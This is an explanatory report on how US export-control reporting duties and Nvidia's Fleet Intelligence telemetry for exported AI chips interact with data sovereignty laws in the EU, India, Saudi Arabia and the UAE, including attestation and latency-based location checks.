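# US compliance telemetry for exported AI chips and the data sovereignty laws of importing countries

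## Background: chip licenses, telemetry and data sovereignty

Data centers use advanced AI chips to train and run artificial intelligence models. The United States controls the export of these chips and increasingly makes access to them depend on records of where they are after delivery, who is using them and sometimes what they run. Compliance telemetry means records sent from a data center to the US government, a chip vendor or an auditor to show that the chips' holders are following the export rules.

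The European Union, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all buy these chips, and all restrict, in different ways, which data may leave their territory or reach a foreign authority. People often call such rules data sovereignty laws, after the idea that a state should govern the data that people and companies produce or hold within its borders. A company running US chips in one of these places can therefore receive instructions from two governments about the same record.

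### How an export license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses and include advanced chips. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each recommend approving an application, denying it or returning it without action, and disagreements go to an interagency dispute process, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. BIS handled about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took an average of 62 days on each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025.

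Under BIS licensing regulations, a license permits a transaction involving the goods, uses and parties named in the application, up to a stated quantity and value. It usually lasts four years. A license condition is a duty or limit that the government attaches to that permission. Some conditions restrict who may receive the goods next. Others require reports, and the regulations mention reports that only the "ultimate consignee", the party abroad that finally receives the goods, can make.

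The exporter is responsible for meeting the license conditions unless a condition is addressed to someone else. It must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them and, if the license requires it, get their written acknowledgment. BIS can therefore impose a reporting condition directly on a foreign data center operator, or impose it on the American exporter, which then has to obtain the records from the operator by contract. The difference may matter a good deal under local law, because a supplier's request under a sales contract is not obviously equivalent to a demand from a foreign government.

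Violating a license condition can bring civil or criminal penalties, and BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice. Conditions continue to apply after shipment, generally until the goods qualify for a license exception or no longer need a license.

Agencies also bargain over license conditions, and officials can change them. Defense Department officials gave GAO seven examples of licenses from which, they said, BIS had removed conditions that the agencies had already agreed on. BIS acknowledged five of the seven but said the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or had no bearing on the transaction. A data center operator therefore cannot determine its obligations from the published regulations alone, and two operators in the same city with the same chips may have different reporting duties.

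### Why Washington wants information after delivery

The oldest worry is diversion, in which goods go to an approved buyer and then on to a forbidden one. BIS looks for it mainly through in-person checks. It told Congress that it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. Those figures cover everything BIS controls, including firearms and satellite parts, so only some of the checks involved chips.

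Smugglers can also fool inspectors. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers made by Super Micro, an American manufacturer, to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The indictment, as reported by Fortune (2026), alleges that the defendants stocked a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers after the real ones had gone. It also alleges that surveillance cameras filmed a defendant and another person using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies, which later fooled the Commerce Department in an audit. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an earlier reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company and installed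 them in a local data center to show inspectors, then shipped them to China.

Attestation is a statement, signed with a secret key held in the chip, that proves which chip it is and what firmware (its built-in control software) it runs. It is attractive because the key is much harder to move than a sticker. However, CNAS cautions that manufacturers do not usually design commercial hardware of this kind to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

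A chip can also serve a barred customer without being moved, because cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet. Some of these companies, known as neoclouds, do little besides rent out AI chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), relays critics' point that a chip in Singapore might be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and its location would be the same in both cases. To police remote use, the government needs to know who the customers are. In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access through data centers in third countries.

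The third concern is what customers do with the chips, above all whether they train AI models for forbidden purposes. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that training a model for a company headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries can require a license when the parties know that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The requirement can arise long after delivery, since US rules treat a change of use or user inside a country as a "transfer" even if the chips do not move. Companies may not avoid the rule by deliberately remaining ignorant. An operator therefore has a reason to keep records of its customers' work even where no license condition requires it to share them.

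### Five classes of record

These concerns call for different information. The table sorts the possible records into five classes, with an invented example of each.

| Class | Example | What an enforcement officer might learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip identity and location | A signed reply from a numbered chip, arriving 4 milliseconds after a server in Frankfurt sent its query | Whether the chip is still near its approved site |
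| 2. Machine health and utilization | "Chip at 94% load for six days, temperature 71°C" | Whether the machine is on and how hard it is working |
| 3. Customer identity | The name of a company renting chips and the country of its parent | Whether a barred company has access |
| 4. Workload logs | "Job 88213, user r.mehta, 512 chips, nine hours" | Whether the pattern of use resembles large-scale training |
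| 5. Content | A file of model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training | What the customer has built |

Class 1, location verification, can require very little data. It checks roughly where a chip is, usually by timing the chip's signed replies to servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometers from the server. CNAS points out that such a check can show that a chip is not in China without revealing its precise position or anything about its use. Collecting so little data also limits the check's value, because it can expose smuggling but cannot identify a customer who uses the chip remotely.

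Class 3 already appears in US rules. A BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) opened a path to licenses for selling certain chips to China and Macau. Under this rule, applicants must give BIS a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The list is part of a license application, not a continuous feed from a machine, but it still puts customers' names in a government file.

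For Class 5, the same rule requires the applicant to verify that a cloud provider will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users the application did not disclose, or without BIS's authorization. This restricts what the provider does with the weights but does not require anyone to send them to the US government. Discussions of "US access to data" sometimes confuse restrictions on content with telemetry that includes content.

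The boundaries between classes are not exact. A utilization reading averaged over a whole building belongs in class 2, but a reading taken every second from one known customer's machines is closer to a workload log. Hardware might also reduce a sensitive record to a harmless summary. CNAS suggests that chips could report the total computing power a customer has used, or the type of training data, without exposing the code or the data.

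### Who receives the records

The most direct recipient of the records is the US government, in practice usually BIS. The company that designed or sold the chips could also receive them, and may want some of the same records for maintenance. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The records could also go to an independent auditor, which would examine them and pass on only a conclusion, such as "all 4,000 chips present, no barred customers found".

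Sending records to a vendor keeps them from the government only as long as the vendor has no duty to pass them on. According to CSIS, the Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required exporters to report credible evidence that chips had been diverted or tampered with. Under such a duty, the vendor would keep ordinary readings and report suspicious ones to the government.

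For the China and Macau licenses described in the Federal Register, US rules already require an independent laboratory to test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal, and BIS can withdraw its qualification at any time and for any reason. The laboratory checks performance specifications and receives no telemetry. Still, the arrangement shows that BIS will accept a private examiner's findings on a technical question, and how much control it expects to keep over the examiner. An importing country might want its own auditor, on quite different terms.

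### Personal data, and three kinds of data rule

Data laws classify information differently from export officials. Their basic category is personal data, which is information about a human being whom the record identifies, or whom someone could identify by combining the record with other information. A name is personal data, and so usually is a username or an employee number, because the employer can look up whose it is. All other data is non-personal, such as a chip's temperature or a building's total power draw. A company's name by itself is normally non-personal, but the name of its contact person is personal data. All five record classes can contain non-personal data, and classes 3, 4 and 5 will often contain personal data as well.

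A localization rule requires a company to store or process certain data inside the country. Some localization rules require only that a copy stay there, while others forbid the data to leave. A transfer rule allows data to go abroad under certain conditions, such as the recipient signing a contract to protect it. A disclosure rule restricts giving data to a foreign government, wherever the data is stored.

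The log line from the table, "Job 88213, user r.mehta, 512 chips, nine hours", might come from a data center in a country with one rule of each kind. The localization rule requires operators to keep a copy of their logs on local servers. The transfer rule allows personal data to go abroad only under an approved contract. The disclosure rule bars companies from giving business records to a foreign government without a ministry's permission. The operator can satisfy the first two rules by keeping the original log on local servers and sending a copy to its American chip vendor under an approved contract. If BIS then asks the operator for the same line, sending it without the ministry's permission would break the disclosure rule.

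Even if the operator deleted the username, the disclosure rule in this example would still cover the line, because it applies to all business records. The deletion might take the line outside the transfer rule, which covers only personal data, but even that is doubtful if the operator can still connect job 88213 to a person.

### Legal conflicts and other objections

The central problem is that the US can require a company to send a record that local law forbids it to send. The company may face a penalty at home if it sends the record and may lose its license if it doesn't.

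Such a conflict arises only if two conditions hold. The US duty must bind someone and cover the particular record; a vendor's invitation to switch on a monitoring service is not enough. The local law must also forbid sending that record to that recipient, with no permit, exception or contract that would make the transfer lawful. If the operator could satisfy BIS with a count of chips instead of a user log, or could get the ministry's permission in a week, it could obey both governments, though the administrative work may be expensive.

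Governments may object to foreign visibility for reasons that have little to do with what any particular record contains. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulators cited claims by American experts that such chips could track their users' location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor. Because the dispute was about what the hardware might be able to do, proof that a given log contained no personal data would not have resolved it. Such a political objection can become a legal conflict if the government writes it into a statute or a procurement rule. Until then, a company that sends the record may offend the government but does not necessarily break the law.

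Customers may also have contractual grounds to object to telemetry. A pharmaceutical company that rents chips for drug research may have a contract that forbids the cloud provider from revealing what the company runs, or even that it is a customer. A provider that sends the log anyway may owe damages even if no data law forbids the transfer. Contracts are easier to change than statutes, and confidentiality clauses often allow disclosures required by law. The wording of the clause determines whether this exception covers a condition in a US export license when the provider is in Mumbai or Riyadh.

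## What US rules and licenses require companies to report

Current US rules mostly require companies to identify their customers, keep the evidence and hand it over when officials ask. They do not require chips to send data continuously to the US government. Reports that companies send BIS without being asked are usually tied to a shipment, a license application or a buyer's special approved status. The most detailed duties may be in the conditions of individual licenses, which BIS does not normally publish. Congress could soon add a duty to verify where chips are.

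### Records that stay on file until officials ask

The most general duty comes from Part 762 of the Export Administration Regulations, BIS's export control rules, which requires companies to keep the documents of a controlled transaction, such as contracts, invoices and correspondence, for five years. The duty covers exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Anyone who must keep such records, inside or outside the United States, must let authorized US officials inspect and copy them on request.

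For a data center, these are mostly records of which chips arrived, where they went and who bought them (classes 1 and 3). A log of a customer's jobs is not ordinarily an export document, but it could arguably become one if the operator relied on it to conclude that a change of use needed no license. Part 762 sets no reporting schedule, so a record can stay in Frankfurt or Mumbai for five years without any US official seeing it, and any legal difficulty would begin when officials request it.

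The regulations also bind companies that never applied for a license. A data center operator outside the United States breaks US law if it knowingly buys graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) that were exported without a required license, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025). This applies even if the chips were already abroad, so an operator buying from a reseller has reason to request and keep the export paperwork.

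### Reports in exchange for easier access

In October 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End User program, which allowed it to approve a foreign data center in advance so that suppliers could ship chips there without a separate license for each sale. In return, the operator had to file reports and accept on-site reviews by US officials. A review may reveal more than a written report because an inspector can ask to see access controls and customer files as well as serial numbers.

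The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended this kind of bargain to most of the world. It required a license for advanced chips going to any country, with exceptions for buyers who supplied information. Under one exception, according to a legal summary on JD Supra, the company receiving the chips had to send BIS a certification within 30 days of the export and notify BIS when it reached its yearly limit. Shipments needed advance notice if their total processing performance (TPP, the measure of computing power in US chip controls) was 3,200,000 or more, which is about 200 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

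Large cloud companies could apply for Universal Validated End User status, which would have let them build data centers almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice to exporters, describes an "intensive application process" in which the company certified that it would follow BIS's guidelines. Among other conditions, BIS required 60 days' notice before the company moved chips between countries.

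All of these reports concerned quantities, places and corporate identities, and none required a customer's workload logs. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The worldwide license requirement was still in *§ 742.6 Regional stability* of the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations, in June 2026, and BIS did not formally rescind it until November. The 2024 data center program is older than the Diffusion Rule, so the rescission did not necessarily end it.

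### License conditions the public cannot read

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized chip exports to G42, a technology company in the UAE, and Humain, an AI company in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis". BIS was still discussing those requirements with the companies when the department announced the approvals.

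The department did not say which records G42 and Humain must supply, or how often. The reports might contain only a quarterly count of chips, or they might equally include customers' names or job logs. Without the wording, any claim about whether the conditions comply with Saudi or Emirati data law is a guess.

BIS's January 2026 rule on selling certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau gives some idea of how the agency drafts such terms when it publishes them. The list of remote users covers only eight places, so the applicant does not have to name every customer, and it does not have to give BIS any model weights. An operator in Riyadh could probably accept a similar condition, because most of its customers would not appear in US files. But BIS may want much more information from a site with 35,000 chips, and the China rule does not prevent it from asking.

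### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS took the position that renting out computing power was not an export, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country. On November 19, 2026, BIS narrowed this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public can still comment on it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

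The new control is in section 744.24 of the regulations. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same rule applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The embargoed countries include China, and US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

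"Knowledge" in US export rules includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot simply avoid asking. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must look beyond a customer's own address for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the embargoed countries.

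#### How many chips reach the threshold

Computing power becomes significant above an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. To find a chip's TPP, one takes the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. The calculation uses whichever number format gives the highest result. Nvidia's published specifications put the standard server version of the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, excluding a speed-up that works only when many of the numbers are zero. Its TPP is therefore:

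1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so about 758 H100s cross the line. They would fill 95 servers of eight chips each.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A GB300 can perform roughly 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 60,000, so 200 of them, or fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, reach the threshold. The Commerce Department approved purchases by G42 and Humain that were each about 175 times as large.

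TPP measures capacity and has no time element, so a customer with access to 800 H100s has the same TPP whether the chips are idle or running at full load. To apply the threshold, an operator mainly needs to know how many chips of each model a customer can use, and does not need a record of every job.

Morrison Foerster, another law firm, explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites whose networks let them work as one by pooling capacity, sharing jobs and keeping copies of the same data. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese and other affected customers from the rest.

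Suppose an operator in Madrid rents 500 H100s to the Spanish subsidiary of a Shenzhen company and 300 to a French startup with a parent in Hong Kong. Together the two customers have access to chips with a combined TPP of about 12.7 million. The rule refers in one place to "an entity" and in another to "companies", so a cautious operator would count both customers' chips together. Moving the startup to a building in Lisbon would lower the combined total only if the two sites were not linked. The operator would miss the problem if it recorded only that one customer was Spanish and the other French.

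#### What the operator has to record

For this control, an operator needs class 3 records covering the whole chain of ownership and an allocation record showing how many chips each customer can use. The allocation record is more detailed than an ordinary utilization reading, but an outsider would learn much less from it than from a workload log.

To spare ordinary businesses, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products, from the license requirement. An operator that wants to rely on this exception needs some evidence of what its customer is running. A signed declaration might be enough, but a skeptical supplier or inspector could ask for job logs, which would add class 4 records to the compliance file.

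Much of the information may cross a border before any government asks for it. For example, a supplier in California must vet a data center in Spain, and the obvious way is to require the operator to answer questions about its customers. The operator then sends the answers to the United States under a sales contract. BIS can later ask the supplier for them without contacting the Spanish operator.

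The duties also continue after delivery. If a data center later begins providing significant computing power to an affected company, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. A company also cannot avoid the rule by building US chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US content does not apply.

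#### The 90-day deadline

Data centers that provided this much computing power to affected companies before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a license, or "face future export restrictions". Counting calendar days, the period ends on February 17, 2027. If an application takes 62 days, BIS's average in 2025, an operator would have to apply by about December 17, 2026 to get a license in time.

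An operator that applies for permission to serve a Chinese customer almost inevitably tells BIS about that customer. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of such past arrangements "contestable". An operator may have to decide whether to tell BIS about business that it considered lawful when it signed the contract.

#### Five countries, and a warning to the others

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies are excluded from this requirement if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips submits certain reports to the government. An Indian or German cloud company does not qualify for the exclusion for a data center in Singapore, even if it runs the site exactly as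 an American competitor would.

None of the four importers is among the five, but the Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting other officials. In the rule, the Commerce Department also warns governments that it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider consequences including import restrictions, new chip license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. It may also put foreign persons involved in evasion on the Entity List, whose members generally need a license to receive US goods, or temporarily bar exports to them.

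The warning does not require any country to change its data laws, and BIS does not treat a privacy statute as tolerance of evasion. But a government that told its operators to refuse all of BIS's questions about Chinese customers would have to consider how US officials would view that.

### What the Chip Security Act would add

The Chip Security Act would address location directly. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment for covered chips sent to or within a foreign country. To the maximum extent practicable, the mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, using techniques feasible at the time.

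Under the bill, a mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the approved site would count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location pings. A company attestation seems to mean a statement by the company, not one signed by the chip. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not guarantee surprise inspections and that the Commerce Department could choose audits over pings.

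The choice between an audit and a ping matters a lot for data law. An audit could take place entirely inside the importing country, with only a count of chips leaving it, while a ping would regularly send a class 1 record to a server that might be abroad. Neither needs to identify a customer. The vendor could be the first to receive the pings, but a reporting duty like the one in the May 2025 Senate version would require it to pass on suspicious results.

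The bill could also affect countries that need no chip license, because the quoted duty applies to covered chips sent to any "foreign country". The law would then require location verification for chips in a French data center, whereas today only a vendor's terms might require it.

As of early December the bill was close to passage but not yet law. Congressional leaders had been moving to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, since at least July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on three export control measures headed for the package. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip bills on December 3, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). His approval was the last one needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban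 Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and Bloomberg expected the package's text within days. Negotiators could still change the March wording, including the one-year deadline.

### Which importers need a license today

The November rule replaced the worldwide license requirement with narrower ones. For destinations other than the five named countries, the license requirement for advanced AI chips now depends mainly on whether the country is in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5. BIS uses these groups to list countries that raise concerns about national security or missile technology, or that are under arms embargoes. Separate rules still require a license for companies from Macau or the embargoed countries, wherever they operate.

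| Importer | Is a license needed because of the destination? | Where duties to supply records come from |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | No | Customer due diligence, record requests and vendor contracts |
| India | No | Customer due diligence, record requests and vendor contracts |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | License conditions, in addition to the duties that apply in the EU and India |
| United Arab Emirates | No for approved entities; uncertain for other buyers | Terms of approved status, in addition to the duties that apply in the EU and India |

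BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official list of country groups, places neither India nor any EU member in Group D. A company in Paris or Bengaluru therefore needs no license based on destination, and BIS could attach a reporting condition only if the company needed a license because of its ownership or its customers. Saudi Arabia is in Group D:4, so Humain and other Saudi buyers depend on licenses and their conditions.

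The UAE was in the same position as Saudi Arabia until July 2026, when BIS (2026) removed it from Groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to Group A:5, which gets the most favorable treatment under license exceptions. For AI chips, however, only buyers on a list benefit. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* explains that no license is needed if the company receiving the chips and the end user are both approved entities. Freifeld's (2026) *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* reports that the list includes G42, its subsidiary Core42, and US companies in the UAE such as Amazon, Apple and xAI.

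Other companies in the UAE can apply to join the list, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Until they do, it is unclear whether chips shipped to them need a license. The November rule seems to exempt them too, because the UAE is no longer in any of the three country groups that trigger a license. But just four months earlier BIS had limited license-free chips to approved entities, and it is unlikely to have dropped that limit by accident. An exporter with an unlisted Emirati buyer would be wise to ask BIS before shipping.

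The July rule that changed G42's status may also have released the company from some of the reporting duties in its 2025 license, because license conditions generally stop applying once the goods no longer need a license. The terms of G42's approved status may have replaced those duties, and G42 may have made separate promises to the US government. Humain's status has not changed, and the conditions on its license still apply.

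## What chip telemetry contains and where it travels

Most buyers in the EU and India need no US license, so a vendor will probably be the first to require telemetry from them. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip monitoring service, which lets them verify "the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". The service already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

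When Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it called the service "opt-in" and promoted it as a way to find overheating parts and wasted capacity. It also said its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Since then, cloud companies in Southeast Asia have reportedly had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

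*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) points out that Nvidia has not set a start date for the new requirement, listed the chips it covers or explained what happens to operators that refuse. The requirement is a commercial term, and the announcement cites no US rule that obliges operators to accept it. But a neocloud that depends on Nvidia's chips may not feel free to decline. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with customers in Malaysia, says the company would adopt the free tool if this helped get its customers approved.

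### What leaves the server

Suppose a neocloud in Frankfurt has a server with eight Nvidia Blackwell chips, one running at 94% load and 71°C. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, that reads the machine's state, including these numbers, but cannot change its settings. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's source code under a license that lets anyone inspect, modify and reuse it.

The operator has to enroll the agent before it can send anything to Nvidia. The operator first creates a token, a kind of temporary password, in Nvidia's online dashboard. The agent then exchanges the token for a credential and saves the addresses of the servers that will receive its data, according to *Usage*, Nvidia's guide to the agent's commands.

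After that, the agent by default sends a health report every minute, updates its inventory of the machine every hour and runs attestation every 24 hours. Operators can set the health report interval anywhere from one second to 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*. At the default setting, each server sends 1,440 health reports a day, so a site with 4,000 chips in eight-chip servers would send 720,000.

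The table sorts the main fields into the five record classes.

| What the service can collect | Class | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed attestation evidence and its pass/fail result | 1 | Shows that the chip is genuine |
| Machine ID, host name and network interfaces | 1 | A host name could include a customer's name if the operator chose it that way |
| Site label, which Nvidia calls a "compute zone" | 1 | The operator assigns it |
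| Temperature, power, clock speed, error codes, memory and disk use | 2 | Ordinary maintenance data |
| Versions of drivers and the operating system | 2 | Ordinary maintenance data |
| Chip utilization, profiling data and network activity | 2 | Closer to class 4 if readings are frequent and the machine has one known customer |
| Machine groups and tags | 2 | Class 3 if the operator writes a customer's name in them |
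| Dashboard account details | 3 | They identify the operator, which is Nvidia's customer, and its staff |

The table includes no job logs and no customer code, data or model weights. Nvidia states that the agent "only collects machine telemetry and state data". However, utilization and power readings can reveal something about a customer's work even without a job name.

Nvidia's documentation leaves it unclear whether container names ever leave the server. The overview of the agent lists "containers" among the things it monitors, but the agent's configuration page lists no container component. Containers are the packages in which operators often run customers' software, and their names can include the name of a customer or a project. An operator can check whether the agent reports these names by having it write a sample of its output to a local file.

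Operators can also turn off individual components. Nvidia's configuration examples turn off profiling, which measures how busy different parts of the chip are. Operators can exclude whole categories of data, such as metrics or machine information, and can disable attestation. Nvidia has not said which of these options a neocloud may still use once the service is compulsory.

Nvidia gets the names of the neocloud's own customers by a different route. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment on that report. If the report is accurate, Nvidia could combine a class 3 list with class 2 readings from the same company's machines, which would reveal more than either alone.

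### How Nvidia checks that a chip is genuine

A temperature reading is weak evidence in an audit, because the operator controls the server and could alter what the agent sends. Attestation is harder to fake because the proof depends on a key inside the chip. Nvidia's process has five steps:

1. The agent asks the chip for measurements of its firmware and configuration. Nvidia calls these measurements "evidence".
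2. The chip signs the evidence with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence over a secure connection to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service.
4. The service compares the evidence with a Reference Integrity Manifest, a file of expected values that Nvidia creates when it builds the chip's firmware. Intel, whose own attestation service works alongside Nvidia's, calls these values "golden measurements".
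5. The service returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence, which displays it in the dashboard.

The signed evidence should also be fresh, or an operator could save a valid reply and send it again after selling the chip. Attestation systems usually prevent this with a nonce, a one-time number that the chip must include in its signed reply. Nvidia's agent stores the address of a nonce server during enrollment.

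A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware responded, but not which country the chip is in or who is renting it. To get a pass, the operator must send class 1 data to Nvidia, because the reference check runs on Nvidia's service.

Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can monitor the older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but does not attest them. Its attestation also does not cover machines running in confidential computing mode, which a customer with especially sensitive work might choose.

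The Hopper limit may come from the service rather than the chips. Developers have demonstrated a location check on H100s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, and such checks would most likely use attestation. Either way, a neocloud cannot currently use Fleet Intelligence to give BIS signed proof of which H100s it has.

### After the reading reaches Nvidia

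The Frankfurt reading appears in a dashboard on NGC, Nvidia's cloud portal. The operator's staff can see graphs of the server's temperature, power and utilization, and download an inventory of the whole fleet as a spreadsheet. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the operator can change. If the service stores every one-minute report, it accumulates 525,600 reports per server over the default period.

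The dashboard's location field is weak evidence of where a server is, because the operator sets it. A newly enrolled server appears as "Unassigned" until the operator puts it in a compute zone, which might stand for a data center, a state or a country. Someone could ship the server to another country without changing the label. Nvidia would presumably see a different network address if the server reconnected from there, but the operator could hide the move by routing the connection through another location, such as Frankfurt.

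Nvidia may have a stronger method for locating chips that it has not documented. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the service could indicate which country chips were in but would not say whether the service could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays to assess location. Nvidia's guides to the agent and the dashboard do not describe this measurement.

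#### What Nvidia has left open

In the user guide and the two announcements, Nvidia does not name the country where it stores the data, which a privacy regulator would want to know. It also does not specify which of its employees or contractors can see an identified customer's readings. Nvidia calls the telemetry "customer managed", which may mean only that the customer controls what its own staff see and how long the service keeps the data.

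Nvidia uses some of the data itself, combining what it calls anonymous fault signals from across its customers to build models that predict failures. It has not explained how it makes those signals anonymous. The open-source agent lets an operator inspect what leaves the server, but not what Nvidia does with it afterward.

Employees who use the dashboard need Nvidia accounts, so the company holds some personal data even if the machine readings contain none. In its general privacy policy, Nvidia (2025) promises people the right to see, correct and erase their personal data.

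What BIS will receive is also unclear. Nvidia's wording suggests that the customer would verify its chips and show BIS the result during an audit, perhaps as a downloaded inventory with attestation results. Nvidia's announcements do not describe a live feed to BIS, but Voltgrid notes that the company has not said whether it will share data with BIS outside audits. US officials could also ask Nvidia for records it holds, as they can with any US supplier.

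#### Keeping the data on site

An operator can use the agent without enrolling it. In offline mode, the agent collects data for a set time and writes it to local files. It can also share its readings with monitoring software on the operator's network. An operator can unenroll the agent, which stops it from exporting data to Nvidia.

An inspector visiting a data center in Riyadh could read a file of chip data there without the data first leaving Saudi Arabia. Nvidia has not said whether it would accept such an inspection in place of enrollment. The file alone would not complete attestation, because Nvidia's service still has to check the chip's evidence against the reference values.

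### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Ping-based location verification, the timing check described earlier, does not rely on the operator's label. The server at a known place, called a landmark, calculates the chip's maximum distance from the time its signed reply takes:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the trip in each direction. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds gives:

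200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers

The chip is therefore at most about 1,000 kilometers away. The earlier figure of 1,500 kilometers for the same delay assumed the speed of light in a vacuum. Someone with a radio or laser link through the air could send signals at close to that speed, so a cautious regulator might use the larger figure.

A chip is usually much closer than its reply time suggests, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. An operator can make a chip look farther away by slowing its reply, but cannot easily make it look closer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal over fiber needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. If a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid reply within 10 milliseconds of its request, the chip that signed the reply is not in Shenzhen.

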